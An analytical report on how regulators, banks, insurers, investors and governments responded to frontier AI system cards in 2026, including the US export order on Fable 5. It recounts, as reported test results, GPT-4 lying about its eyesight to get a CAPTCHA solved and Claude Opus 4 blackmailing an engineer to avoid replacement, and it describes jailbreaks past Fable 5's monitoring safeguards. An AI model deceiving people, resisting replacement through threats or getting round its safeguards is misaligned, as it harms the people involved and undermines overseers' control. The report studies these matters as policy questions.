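American officials had talked about Mythos from the start. In a speech in May, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, used it as an example of how quickly AI's abilities can change (Bowman, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*). In late September, according to Campbell (2026, *Bowman*), she argued that boards and managers should actively work to prevent cyber incidents, while supervisors should tailor their oversight to a bank's size and complexity.

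On 4 November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the main supervisory document of the autumn, a framework for its examiners. The framework covers AI that banks use in ordinary business, such as lending decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service. The bulletin, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), takes its title from the term the agency now uses for AI, following a recent executive order. The OCC says it prepared the text with the help of AI and that a human reviewed, edited and approved it.

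The framework has sixteen components, from data governance to internal audit. Its central principle is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow, however simple or advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a basic rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Examiners should look at how AI adds to the risks they already examine, such as credit and compliance, rather than treat it as a separate category of risk.

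Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks and contains no enforceable requirements. The framework therefore cannot oblige a bank to obtain or use a developer's system card. Risk from outside suppliers is one of its sixteen components, so an examiner might ask what a bank knows about a model it has bought, and the card would be an obvious document to show. But the framework's central principle is about what the bank allows the model to do, which no developer can describe in a card.

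American guidance on model risk would be a more natural place for system cards, since it covers how banks should validate products from outside suppliers. But when the OCC updated that guidance, it left out generative and agentic AI, the kinds of model for which developers write system cards, as too new and fast-changing. According to the OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), the agency proposed new guidance in September on managing risks from third parties. The proposal could give regulators another chance to address the subject.

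Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr gave a speech on 16 November, *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026), which he said was his fourth in a year devoted entirely to AI. Reuters' *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports his concerns that traders who rely on AI models might all move in the same direction, that self-learning algorithms might manipulate markets, and that a bank might be unable to tell whether an AI agent trying to use a customer's account has the customer's permission. The speech did not require banks to use developers' safety reports, because a speech cannot impose duties on them.

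Barr was building on the Fed's latest Financial Stability Report, for which 87% of the contacts surveyed cited AI as a salient risk. They mentioned cyberattacks, complicated financing for AI projects, and a fall in share prices if AI companies' earnings disappointed, so the figure doesn't reflect alarm about models like Mythos alone.

### How much was new?

Much of what financial authorities told banks after developers announced the latest models was existing policy with a more urgent explanation. Authorities already took cyberattacks very seriously, and those in Britain had been building their framework for cyber resilience since 2013. In a Bank of England survey from the first half of 2026, before the announcements, 82% of respondents put a cyberattack among their top five risks to the British financial system.

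| Measure | Existing basis | What was new | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAS advisory, 17 April | Basic security controls | Check whether patching can keep pace with AI | Advice |
| UK joint statement, 15 May | Operational resilience rules | Boards to understand frontier AI; firms to fix flaws in bulk | No new requirements |
| CMORG guidance, 4 June | Existing work on resilience | Fixing times may have to fall from weeks to days | Guidance |
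| FSB consultation, June | Work on firms' adoption of AI | Some elements relevant to frontier cyber risk | Consultation |
| ESRB warning, 25 June | EU law on digital resilience | Call for European access to frontier models | Warning, mainly to authorities |
| ECB letter to large banks | Banks' own cyber-risk strategies | Action plan by 31 October | Supervisory expectation with a deadline |
| Bank of England report, July | Existing resilience framework | Three scenarios; possible higher standards for recovery | Analysis and endorsement of the May statement |
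| OCC framework, 4 November | Existing risk-management practices | Considerations for banks' own use of AI | No requirements for banks |

Authorities would probably not have written some of these documents without the models of spring 2026. MAS named the two models that prompted its advisory, and the ECB's deadline and CMORG's shorter fixing times make sense only as responses to a sudden change. The ESRB demanded access because there were powerful models that Europeans could not use. Regulators would have needed something like the OCC's framework and the FSB's consultation even if Mythos had been no better at hacking than its predecessors, because banks were adopting AI anyway.

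Repeating old advice was reasonable, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers the established basics, such as prompt patching and careful access control, the most effective near-term defence against AI-enabled attacks. A bank that had neglected these basics had more to gain from catching up on them than from studying a particular model. In the Bank's summary, none of the five areas in the British statement involves reading a developer's safety report.

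The old rules fit less well where they assume that patches arrive at a pace people can manage. The ESRB says that patching in finance is mostly reactive and based on periodic updates, and that this may no longer be enough. In their statement, the British authorities ask banks to patch faster and also to control the resulting disruption. The ESRB describes the conflict between these two aims but doesn't tell banks which risk to accept when they can't avoid both. The bank in the example would not know whether its supervisor preferred 210 open flaws or two or three outages. There may be no single answer, because the choice depends on the flaw and the service, but without guidance a cautious manager may choose the risk that is less likely to get the bank blamed.

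Smaller firms have the fewest options. Unlike large banks, which can hire more testers, a small bank may have to wait for its software supplier to send a fix and trust that it works. The Bank of England notes that smaller firms often have simpler systems but fewer security staff and less money for the extra work, and it supports shared tools and defences for them. The ESRB fears that the weakest institution could affect the stability of the whole financial system.

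## How did banks, insurers and investors respond?

JPMorgan Chase was the only bank among the twelve launch partners that Anthropic named for Project Glasswing, but several other large American banks were working with Mythos Preview by mid-April. In June, Anthropic added organisations in more than 15 countries without naming them, so outsiders cannot tell how many banks are in the programme.

The best evidence on what access achieved comes from the companies that supply banks with software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May, with Chinese and Russian technology firms that Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Attackers did not seem to benefit from the extra disclosures. Before the launch, they exploited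 1.4% of these firms' disclosed flaws within a month, and that share then fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms.

A bank gains from this whether or not it has the model, because it runs software from Microsoft, Cisco and the other partners. It also has many more fixes to install. Mosk could see when a supplier released a fix but not whether customers installed it, the step that banks struggle with. The study also provides little evidence about JPMorgan's own systems, because public catalogues of software flaws rarely include those in a bank's internal systems.

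### "Prepared", but short of time

CMORG, the British resilience group, met on 22 April to discuss Mythos. According to Bloomberg Law's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026), the group concluded that the industry was "prepared" for both the risks of frontier AI and its opportunities for growth and efficiency.

British banks were still waiting for access to Mythos five weeks later, so they can't have based this conclusion on running the model against their own systems. "Prepared" more likely meant that firms had plans, staff and procedures for dealing with cyberattacks in general. That was a generous use of the word, because a bank could have sound procedures in April and still need to speed them up considerably to meet the group's June guidance.

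In a July commentary on the Bank of England's stability report, the trade body UK Finance (2026) wrote that the underlying risks were not new, but that firms had less time to manage them. It also called the growing volume of discovered flaws a systemic risk itself. According to UK Finance, Anthropic had disclosed only 1,596, or about 7%, of the 23,019 candidate flaws that Bailey cited in his letter, so much of the work was still to come. UK Finance drew on the Bank's report, government testing and counts of flaws, and did not mention a system card.

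ORX, an association for people who manage operational risk at financial firms, also gathered its members' views. The public introduction to its *Claude Mythos: Early industry responses* lists their main concerns as managing flaws, the capacity to repair them and risk from outside suppliers. Only members and subscribers get the detailed findings. Restricting access is a sensible way to get candid answers from banks about their weaknesses, but a small firm outside the association learns little from what larger ones have tried.

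ORX wrote that Anthropic "claims" the model finds flaws better than all but the most skilled people. But the Swiss bank Vontobel, in an investment idea for clients, stated as fact that the model had found thousands of flaws in every major operating system and browser. This is the strong version of the claim, from Anthropic's launch announcement. Vontobel also mistakenly included Microsoft and Apple among the about 40 organisations it said had been given the model. Those companies were launch partners, and the 40 or so organisations were additional.

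Banks' quarterly filings are a poor test of how seriously they took this. American rules require a listed company to update its risk warnings in a quarterly report only when they have materially changed, and large banks already warn investors about cyberattacks every year. A bank could therefore spend heavily on Mythos and never name it in a filing. But a listed company must report an actual attack within four business days of deciding that it is material.

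### The problem for insurers

Insurers can pay for cyberattacks as long as their customers do not all suffer one at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of making a claim in a given year. If the attacks are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will very rarely get more than 20. Now suppose all the firms use the same program, and the only danger is a single flaw that would hit them all. The insurer still averages ten claims a year, but it gets none in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 in the other, so it needs far more capital to survive the bad year.

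A model that finds flaws in widely used software could make the second pattern more likely if attackers had it, or less likely if suppliers used it first. That makes the Mythos Preview card relevant to insurers. But an underwriter also needs to know which programs its customers share and how quickly they install fixes, and no AI developer can provide that information.

In the prospectus for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). The warning came from a buyer of insurance, and it is not evidence that insurers had withdrawn cover or raised prices.

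### Cybersecurity shares fell, then rose

Investors in cybersecurity companies reacted to Mythos before the card existed. On 27 March, the day after the leak of Anthropic's draft announcement became public, shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks, Okta and four other companies fell 5% to 11%. Investors worried that better AI would reduce demand for traditional security products (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*). Finance officials were soon considering a different risk, attacks on banks.

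Shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks recovered some of their losses on 7 April, when Anthropic launched Glasswing and published the card. Webull's *Anthropic Locks Down Claude Mythos Over Hack Risk* reports that CrowdStrike gained 6.2% that day and Palo Alto Networks nearly 5%, after they fell 7% and 6% in a single session in late March. CrowdStrike rose another 5.3% on 8 April, to $445.70, according to AlphaStreet's *CrowdStrike Holdings Shares Jump 5.3%* (2026).

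The leaked draft had already contained the central warning about the model, so the warning was not new when the shares rose in April. Webull attributes the rise to the news that Anthropic had chosen CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks as partners, which made them look more like users of the model and less like businesses it threatened. If that is right, investors cared more about the choice of partners than about the test results. It's also hard to predict how the test results alone should have moved the shares, because a more capable model might replace security products or might frighten customers into buying more of them.

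Even in the March fall, some investors may have been selling in response to a product that had been available for a month, rather than to the leak. Quinn's *Claude's Security Plugin Sends Cyber Stocks Tumbling* reports that CrowdStrike, Zscaler and SentinelOne fell on 23 February after Anthropic introduced Claude Code Security, a tool that scans software for flaws and suggests repairs. *Anthropic leak and a cybersecurity sell-off* (2026), a note from the broker XTB, links the fall on 27 March to the leak but also discusses the tool. Analysts at the bank Berenberg, quoted by the investment platform Hargreaves Lansdown, thought the abilities under discussion were not new in principle because Claude already had such features.

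### How an event study works

An event study is the standard way to test whether news moved a share price. A share's change on the day is a poor measure by itself, because most shares rise and fall with the market. Researchers therefore estimate what the share would normally have returned given the market's move that day, and subtract it from the actual return. The difference is the abnormal return:

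**abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)**

Here β (beta) measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α (alpha) is its usual return on a day when the market is flat. Researchers estimate both from a period before the event. *The Price of Permission* (2026), a study of changes to stock market indexes, uses the period from 250 to 30 trading days before. Ending the period 30 days before the event helps keep rumours about it out of the estimates.

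News can take several days to reach all investors, so researchers also add up the abnormal returns for each day in a chosen window:

**cumulative abnormal return = abnormal return on day 1 + day 2 + … + last day**

CrowdStrike's reported price moves can illustrate the calculation. Assume round numbers, not estimates, of zero for its α and 1.2 for its β, so that it normally moves 1.2% when the market moves 1%. *Cybersecurity Stocks Plummet Amid Anthropic's AI Model Leak*, from the automated news digest ThreatCluster, reports that the S&P 500 fell about 1% on 27 March. This source is weak but good enough for an illustration. For 7 and 8 April, the table shows two possible market moves.

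| Window | Market return | CrowdStrike's actual return | Predicted return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 March | −1% | −7.0% | −1.2% | −5.8% |
| 7–8 April, if the market was flat | 0% | +11.5% | 0% | +11.5% |
| 7–8 April, if the market rose 3% | +3% | +11.5% | +3.6% | +7.9% |

The next step is to check whether an abnormal return is larger than the share's ordinary fluctuations. If CrowdStrike's daily abnormal returns normally have a standard deviation of 2.5%, the fall on 27 March is 2.3 standard deviations from zero. Researchers usually treat anything beyond about two as unlikely to be chance. On the same assumption, the standard deviation over two days is about 3.5%, which is 2.5% multiplied by the square root of two. The two-day gain in April is therefore 3.3 standard deviations if the market was flat but 2.2 if it rose by 3%, so the evidence would be much weaker if the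 whole market had a good week.

Investors tend to buy and sell shares in security companies together, so when seven of these stocks fall on the same day, the falls are only partly independent evidence. A careful study allows for this or treats the group as a single portfolio.

A large abnormal return shows that a share's price moved unusually. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that the return can be attributed to one piece of news only if the event window contains no other important news. The same review notes that event studies measure the cost investors expect, which can differ greatly from the actual cost.

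### Why the card's own effect is hard to isolate

Researchers can't tell from daily share prices how investors reacted to the Mythos Preview system card, because Anthropic published it alongside its companion documents and the press reported on all of them together. Minute-by-minute prices might help if Anthropic had released the documents an hour or two apart. Even then, few investors could have absorbed the card's 245 pages before trading on the headlines.

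Wider events, above all the war in the Middle East, add to the problem. The β in the formula removes the war's usual effect through the overall market, but not any additional effect on one industry, such as greater demand for cybersecurity when governments fear retaliation by hackers.

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares share prices after the releases of two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. Here too, other events make the models' effect hard to isolate. Companies reported earnings in both periods, and the second also included a general fall in chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, therefore describes the price changes without estimating how much of them the models caused.

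The comparison is still informative because the losses were spread differently across companies. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% in both windows. In 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost 17.0%, apparently because investors inferred from DeepSeek's low reported costs that AI would need fewer chips. In 2026 Nvidia lost only 4.6%, while the rival Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax lost 35.1% and 17.1%. Taboga argues that investors saw Kimi K3 as a new competitor at the usual price. Looking at which companies gain and lose can therefore help show how investors understood the news, even when nobody can say exactly how much of each fall it caused. The rise of the two security partners is a similar clue to how investors understood Mythos.

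Averaging over many releases is another way to reduce the influence of unrelated events. In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) ranked companies by how closely their shares followed growth in AI use. Around releases by leading developers, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7% over five days. Adjusting for other known influences on share prices cut the gap nearly in half, to 0.9%, and weakened the statistical evidence for it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), another study of model releases, also adjusts for expected market volatility and the tone of the news.

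None of these adjustments would separate the effect of a card from that of its launch announcement, because developers normally publish the two together. A change to the card alone would be a better test. Anthropic made one in June, when it published a corrected risk rating without a new model. But a visible reaction from investors was unlikely, because the correction only brought the card's summary into line with its full assessment and Anthropic's shares were not yet listed on a stock exchange.

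For bank shares, the most interesting date is probably 9 April, two days after the card, when Bloomberg revealed that Bessent and Powell had warned the bank chiefs. That news was about a threat to banks specifically. But bank shares also respond to interest rates and the war, and a window of more than a few days would include the largest American banks' first-quarter results, which come out in mid-April. If bank shares barely moved, investors might have judged the danger small or expected governments to rescue any bank that got into trouble.

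### Why investors in Anthropic might read its cards

A system card matters more directly to anyone buying shares in the company that wrote it. It can report decisions that affect revenue, such as Anthropic's decision in April not to sell its most capable model to the general public. It can also show that safeguards will block some of the work customers want to do, and it records incidents that might lead to lawsuits or new regulation. In one respect, a card may give investors better information than an advertisement, because the developer includes test failures as well as successes.

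Anthropic was preparing to go public for much of the period in which these cards appeared. On 1 June, it announced that it had confidentially sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission a draft S-1, the form a company must file before it first sells shares to the public (Anthropic, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially submits draft S-1 to the SEC*). It made the S-1 public on 26 October, and published at least four system cards between those two dates.

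Under American law, a company generally may not offer shares before it files publicly, and publicity that stirs up interest in the company can count as an offer. Anthropic's notice of 1 June cites Rule 135, which allows a brief announcement of a planned sale. Rule 169 protects factual business information that a company regularly publishes for customers and others who are not acting as investors. System cards fit this description fairly well, since Anthropic had published them for years before the sale. The protection would be weaker if the company changed the cards' style or timing to impress investors, and it does not cover forecasts.

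### How securities law treats claims about safety

Once the shares are on sale, buyers can sue the company over a material false statement or misleading omission in the S-1 without proving that anybody meant to deceive them. "Material" roughly means that a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. This rule doesn't cover a system card unless the company puts the card's contents into the S-1.

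The general ban on securities fraud is broader and can apply to any public statement that investors might rely on, including one in a system card. But the person suing must show that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, so it would be hard to base a fraud case on an honest mistake in a 300-page card. The wrong risk rating in the June summary would be an especially weak basis, since it made the model look more dangerous than Anthropic believed it to be.

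Many of the most important statements in a card are judgements, such as that a model's risk is "very low". In its 2015 *Omnicare* decision, the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a company's offering documents is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead investors if the company omits important facts about how it reached the opinion. If a developer repeats a safety judgement in its prospectus and investors sue, the card could help the developer's defence because it sets out the tests behind the judgement. It could also help the investors if it shows that staff had doubts which the prospectus omits.

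Courts have also objected when companies describe something that has already happened as a mere possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors proceed with a case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, partly because Alphabet had warned of security problems in general terms when it allegedly knew of a real one. Anthropic's lawyers seem to have had this danger in mind when the company wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). System cards contain dated accounts of such failures, so investors can use them to check whether the prospectus presents a known problem as hypothetical.

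### What Anthropic told investors

The risk section of Anthropic's S-1 is unusually long, at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public (Mills 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). It stands out less among recent filings, since the quantum computing company Quantinuum's had 50,400. The law encourages length because it gives special protection to forecasts accompanied by suitable warnings, but only for companies that are already listed. A company's first share sale isn't covered, so its lawyers have good reason to list every danger they can think of.

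Anthropic's S-1 covers some of the same subjects as the system cards. Anthropic warns in it that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that its best models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. It adds that models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their aims, so it may become less able to measure how well they follow its intentions. This last warning applies directly to the system cards, whose longest chapters report such measurements. None of these passages mentions a system card, but they are only a few quotations from a filing of about 300 pages, and Anthropic may cite one elsewhere.

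Investors who read both documents may find the difference in tone confusing. In the April card, Anthropic concludes that catastrophic risks "remain low", while in the S-1 it raises the possibility of human extinction. The card's conclusion applies to one model under particular safeguards, whereas the S-1 warning is about where the technology could lead. Companies also have a legal incentive to include dangers in a prospectus, because investors are more likely to sue over one that was left out than over one that never materialises.

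Despite the dramatic quotations, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that the company was playing down the danger. In his view, it tried to look like a normal company by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most problems with its models' behaviour as ordinary technical ones. He also says that standard legal language fills much of the filing, so readers can miss the warnings it does contain.

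Anthropic also told investors that its position on safety could cost it money. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes the company's warning of "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". System cards are part of that public position, so a shareholder who cared only about profit might prefer shorter, less candid ones. Another might value candour because hidden problems tend to be more expensive later.

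Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing contains little about the risks the rest of the public faces, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. The closest existing document is the system card. However, the Securities and Exchange Commission does not review system cards as it does IPO filings, and members of the public who rely on one have no equivalent of a shareholder's right to sue.

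## Why did some system cards move governments when others did not?

Most system cards have had no visible effect on governments, and the exceptions are hard to predict from how alarming a card is. Some frightening test results led to headlines but no government action. In April 2026, finance officials reacted very differently to two models that the British government's testers had scored about equally.

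### GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4

OpenAI released GPT-4 to paying customers in March 2023 with a 60-page system card. Its most quoted passage describes a test in which the model asked a freelance worker to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. OpenAI was reassuring about hacking, reporting that GPT-4 did not improve on existing tools for exploiting software flaws.

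ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was the main reason governments gave AI so much attention that spring. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month over its use of personal data, and the White House invited the heads of four AI companies to discuss AI in general. Neither step depended on the card, though an advocacy group used it as evidence in a complaint to the Federal Trade Commission. The card may have had more influence as an example of what to publish. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House they would report on the abilities, limits and safety tests of important new models.

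Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, described more disturbing behavior in a test set at a fictional company. The model learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In one version of the test, it threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. Anthropic had deliberately left it few other options, but newspapers around the world reported the blackmail. Anthropic still sold the model, with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon. American and British government institutes had tested it before release.

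No government is publicly known to have restricted Claude Opus 4 or called an emergency meeting about it, even though its system card described the model attempting blackmail in a test set at an invented company, and government testers already knew the model. This may be partly because the blackmail gave no particular agency anything to do. A bank supervisor cannot act on a threat made in an invented company, but it can ask banks how quickly they repair a flaw in their operating systems.

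### Two cards in April 2026

Mythos Preview gave finance officials that kind of task, and American officials called in the bank chiefs on the day Anthropic published the card. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) followed sixteen days later, on 23 April. OpenAI had tested the model for advanced hacking and biology skills, collected feedback from nearly 200 partners and put it on sale with what it called "our strongest set of safeguards to date". The card is much shorter than Anthropic's, with the last topics, including AISI's tests of the cyber safeguards, listed on page 42 of the printed version.

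A week after the release, AISI published results that put GPT-5.5 on a par with Mythos Preview, according to The Decoder. Willison (2026) noted that, unlike Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 was already available to anyone.

No comparable summons of bank chiefs over GPT-5.5 is publicly known. If officials were responding only to a model's capabilities and availability, a model on general sale should have worried them at least as much as one that Anthropic was withholding. OpenAI's safeguards partly explain the difference, but OpenAI was also the main evaluator of those safeguards.

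Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 may have been less equal than AISI's April scores suggested. In its June card, Anthropic compares them on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into working attacks. Mythos Preview reached 69% of the milestones and GPT-5.5 reached 34%. Anthropic ran this comparison itself, but AISI reports in the same card that Anthropic's newer model did about as well as Mythos Preview on expert-level tasks and better than GPT-5.5. American officials may have seen similar evidence in April from tests they did not publish.

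GPT-5.5 still affected policy, though less visibly. Bailey's letter and the ESRB's report show that it helped turn a concern about one company's model into a concern about a type of model. AISI wrote that both models had substantially exceeded its earlier estimates of how fast cyber abilities were growing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) shows that by 5 May the company was treating even its everyday chat model as "High" capability in cybersecurity.

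### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June, the American government went much further than holding a meeting. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, with a joint system card. Because the two are the same model, the case for selling Fable 5 to the public depended on its extra safeguards.

Anthropic's card describes how the cyber safeguards work. A monitoring program scans the model's internal activity during every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. If it is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most services. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 would give attackers no more help than Opus 4.8 did. When Anthropic ran ExploitBench on Fable 5, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts.

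Those attempts did not test the safeguards against jailbreaking, meaning deliberate efforts to get round them. Anthropic says in the card that jailbreaking is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", and that it expected the safeguards to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts. In its launch post, Anthropic adds that outside testers had worked for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

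But the card also reports that AISI's testers took only a few hours to find a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably get it to complete one. AISI warned against treating the time this took as a measure of how strong the safeguards were. AISI was still testing the model when Anthropic released it.

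The government acted three days after the launch. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with senior officials on Thursday, after Amazon researchers had got the model to give them restricted information about cyberattacks. Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic and sells its models to cloud customers. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or because the government had asked for feedback. Several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed. On one of them, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had summoned the banks in April, reportedly told Amodei that he was making a bad decision.

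On Friday evening, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick placed both models under export controls. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that he cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain or use the models. The order covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

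The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests that Lutnick probably relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. The department had mostly used that power to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and had never before used it against all foreigners everywhere. Ten days before the export order, President Trump had signed an executive order on voluntary testing of advanced models which, as Axios noted, deliberately avoided licensing.

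### Anthropic's reply and the return of the models

Anthropic complied the same evening but objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It also said it had warned at launch that narrow jailbreaks were possible. Recalling a model over one, it argued, would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to every company. Anthropic did not dispute that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted them to do so through a transparent process set out in law.

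Each side blamed the other for the breakdown. White House adviser David Sacks said that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before the launch and approved it. If so, officials set aside their own judgement as well as Anthropic's. But an administration official told Axios that the government had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

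More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic that Sunday, and the company's engineers went to Washington. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of what changed. The company trained a new safeguard that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless programming work. It also reproduced Amazon's findings with Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which could all find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one attack demonstration that Amazon had obtained. Anthropic says the Commerce Department's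 AI testers considered both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

Lutnick also set conditions. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and tell the government about malicious use. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. None of these commitments would obviously keep out a foreign intelligence service, since foreigners regained access along with everyone else. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it remained unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department on that point.

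### What the government set aside

The two sides disagreed mainly about how large a gap in the safeguards was acceptable, and less about whether gaps existed. Anthropic had acknowledged in the card that somebody would probably get past its safeguards, and had published AISI's partial success in doing so. Even when a developer reports in a card how often its safeguards fail, the government decides for itself how many failures to accept.

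Officials had no agreed scale for making that decision. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how much work an attack still requires and how easily others could find the method. A jailbreak that attackers were using to devastate banking systems would be in the most severe class. Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's retests are right, since weaker models could do the same things. If officials had been working from a shared scale in June, they might have asked for a fix and left the model on sale.

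The retests are good evidence that this jailbreak was minor, though the company with the most to lose ran them. They are weaker evidence on whether someone might have found a worse one the following week, which was a reasonable worry because AISI had not finished its work. The government has not published its evidence or reasoning, so outsiders can't check whether officials had better information than Anthropic or overreacted to a phone call.

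American officials quickly believed Anthropic in April when it warned that a model was dangerous, but they were much less willing to believe it in June when it said that a model of the same class was safe to sell. This was sensible, because Anthropic was forgoing sales when it gave the warning and launching a product when it gave the reassurance. Reassurances are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI called its safeguards its strongest to date in April and its "most robust yet" in July, in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), while Anthropic called Fable 5's safeguards the strongest it had ever applied. Even if all three statements were true, an official could not tell from them which product was safest.

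Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Nolan that the order might discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. A company that saw a competitor lose its main product over a narrow jailbreak has a reason to describe its own weaknesses more vaguely. But officials would probably react more harshly if they discovered a weakness that the company had kept quiet about.

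European politicians mostly drew a lesson about depending on infrastructure that others control. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe said that those who control it can unplug it. On 25 June, while the order was still in force, the ESRB called for European access to frontier models. The complaint behind that call went back to April, but the order had just shown how quickly the US government could take a model away from a European bank.

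### A late card in Britain

Legislators have also protested when a card was missing. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a timeline by a group campaigning to pause AI development, says Google explained that the release was only experimental. Google published a model card on 16 April and added a mention of outside testing on 28 April, but did not name the testers.

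At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to say whether governments were involved in assessing its models. In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), dated 29 August, British parliamentarians call the release "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They ask Google DeepMind to accept that a model is deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for future safety reports, and to say which government agencies and outside groups tested each model and when. The letter first had 60 signatories and now has 63, including members of the devolved legislatures.

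*British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that testers including AISI had checked Gemini 2.5. This partly answered the complaint, but the quoted reply did not say whether AISI had tested the model before its release. The article describes Google's first card as six pages long and Meta's card for Llama 4 as about as thin. OpenAI had published no safety report for GPT-4.1, which it did not regard as a frontier model. Safety researchers criticised Meta too, but the letter concerned only Google.

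The missing report was an easy political target because legislators need no technical knowledge to see that a promised document is late. The signatories did not have to show that Gemini was dangerous, and their letter does not identify any harm it had caused. Campaigners had also emailed members of parliament asking them to sign. Ministers were milder than the signatories. When asked in July about Google's compliance, the technology minister Feryal Clark said that the government expected all companies to stand by their agreements, and she welcomed a recent safety framework from Google (Parallel Parliament, *Google*, 2025). The Seoul commitments were voluntary, so neither ministers nor parliamentarians could penalise a company for breaking them.

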